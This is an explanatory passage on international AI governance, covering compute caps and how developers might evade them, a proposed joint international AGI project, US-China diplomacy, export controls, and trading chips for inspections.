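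Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across separate sites. Small groups of chips can generate the model's attempts at tasks independently, much as they would generate answers for customers, while a central site updates the model and sends out new parameters. Sending a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, so the sites don't need special links. An inspector who sees only power use and network traffic may mistake a large reinforcement-learning run for a busy chatbot service.

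A developer can also easily evade a limit on each run by stopping at 9 × 10²² FLOP and starting another run from the resulting model. The rule has to count all the training a model and its ancestors have received, and perhaps the computation a rival used to train a model that the developer distilled. Even that would miss the computation reasoning models use on each answer, which also improves their performance. A cap on training can delay the most capable models, but it probably needs to be combined with separate limits on the use of very large clusters for AI research.

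### Replacing rival runs with one joint project

States could stop everyone's separate runs and build advanced AI together, instead of limiting all runs equally. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, and a moratorium for everyone else.

A single joint run would remove the main reason to hurry and leave fewer chances of an accident. It would be safer than the five independent runs in the earlier example unless its own risk exceeded 9.6%. The risk might be that high if the partners pooled their chips for a run far larger than any of them would have tried alone. They would also have no rival model to compare theirs with, and no second team to notice a mistake they all shared.

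A joint project needs most of the same verification as a cap, because it loses its purpose if a member keeps a secret project at home. Members would also be unusually well placed to run a secret project, because their scientists would learn the methods by working on the joint one. If the partnership collapsed, each country could resume the race with everything the joint project had discovered.

The bigger objection is that whoever controlled the only advanced AI in the world could use it against other countries or their own citizens, with no competitors to act as a check. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposes merging even only the American and allied efforts, mainly for this reason. A project that included China would be harder for one government to seize, but small groups inside it, or the people who guard its computers, might still gain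 control.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the consortium that built the first global satellite network. Intelsat began in 1964 with votes in proportion to investment. This gave the United States about 61% of the votes, which helped persuade it to share the technology. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network. An AI project on the same terms might unite America's allies but leave the race with China unchanged.

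If the two superpowers had equal shares in a joint project, they could require both to agree before a training run starts but let either one stop it. Neither could then use the project to move ahead alone. Either could still threaten to halt the project to win an unrelated dispute, so other members would want protection for services, such as hospitals, that had come to rely on its models.

The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed while only one country had the weapon. An AI project would face the same dispute about who gives up an advantage first, and it would also involve several companies' property.

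### Official positions and the bargain over chips

In public, China is more willing than the United States to discuss international rules. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposes global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, though he also said the technology has harmful elements that need careful management. In September he agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

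Each country's position suits its own interests. At 35% of peak speed, Horinger could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days. If both countries capped runs at that size, the United States could no longer use its much larger supply of chips to train larger models, though it could still do more experiments and serve more customers. The United States would therefore concede more by accepting a cap, but China may concede more by accepting inspections, since it would have to open its sites and chip factories to foreigners while it was still behind. Xi's calls for coordination don't show that he would accept this, and neither government has offered to limit its own runs.

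The United States limits the size of Chinese runs without China's consent, through export controls. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes both countries easing restrictions before and around the May summit. Washington relaxed controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and Beijing suspended controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. AsiaOne reports that the new restrictions also cover data centers abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power, and that the H200 remains the best chip China can buy with a license. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the tests facing the improved relationship.

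Supporters of the controls can cite the delays Moonshot expects if it loses its overseas computing. Bessent argues that American labs must keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Fewer chips in China would also leave inspectors with less to check.

But export controls may make a later agreement harder to verify by pushing China to make its own chips. When a Chinese developer rents chips in a foreign data center, the operator knows who the customer is, can measure how much computing it uses and can cut it off. When Nvidia chips are sold to China under license, the seller at least has a record of them. Foreign companies have no such records of chips that China makes itself. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chip supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States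 can still offer chips that China can't make, but the offer will lose value as Chinese production improves.

The United States and China could trade chips for inspections, similar to the bargain Stafford and Trager modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China could register its large clusters and admit inspectors, and the United States could license more chips for the registered sites. An H200 does about as much computing as an H100, so some 80,000 of them would match all the computing power at Horinger. But China could expel the inspectors after the chips arrived, and the United States couldn't get the chips back. Delivering a small batch after each successful inspection would limit what either side could lose. Chips that stop working unless the seller renews a code would protect the United States better, but they would let a rival switch off China's data centers. China might accept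 that only if American data centers were equally exposed, as *AI 2040* proposes.

No such trade has been publicly proposed. Chips and AI are also harder subjects than farm goods. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) expects the two governments to favor farm goods because quick results can build trust. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027.
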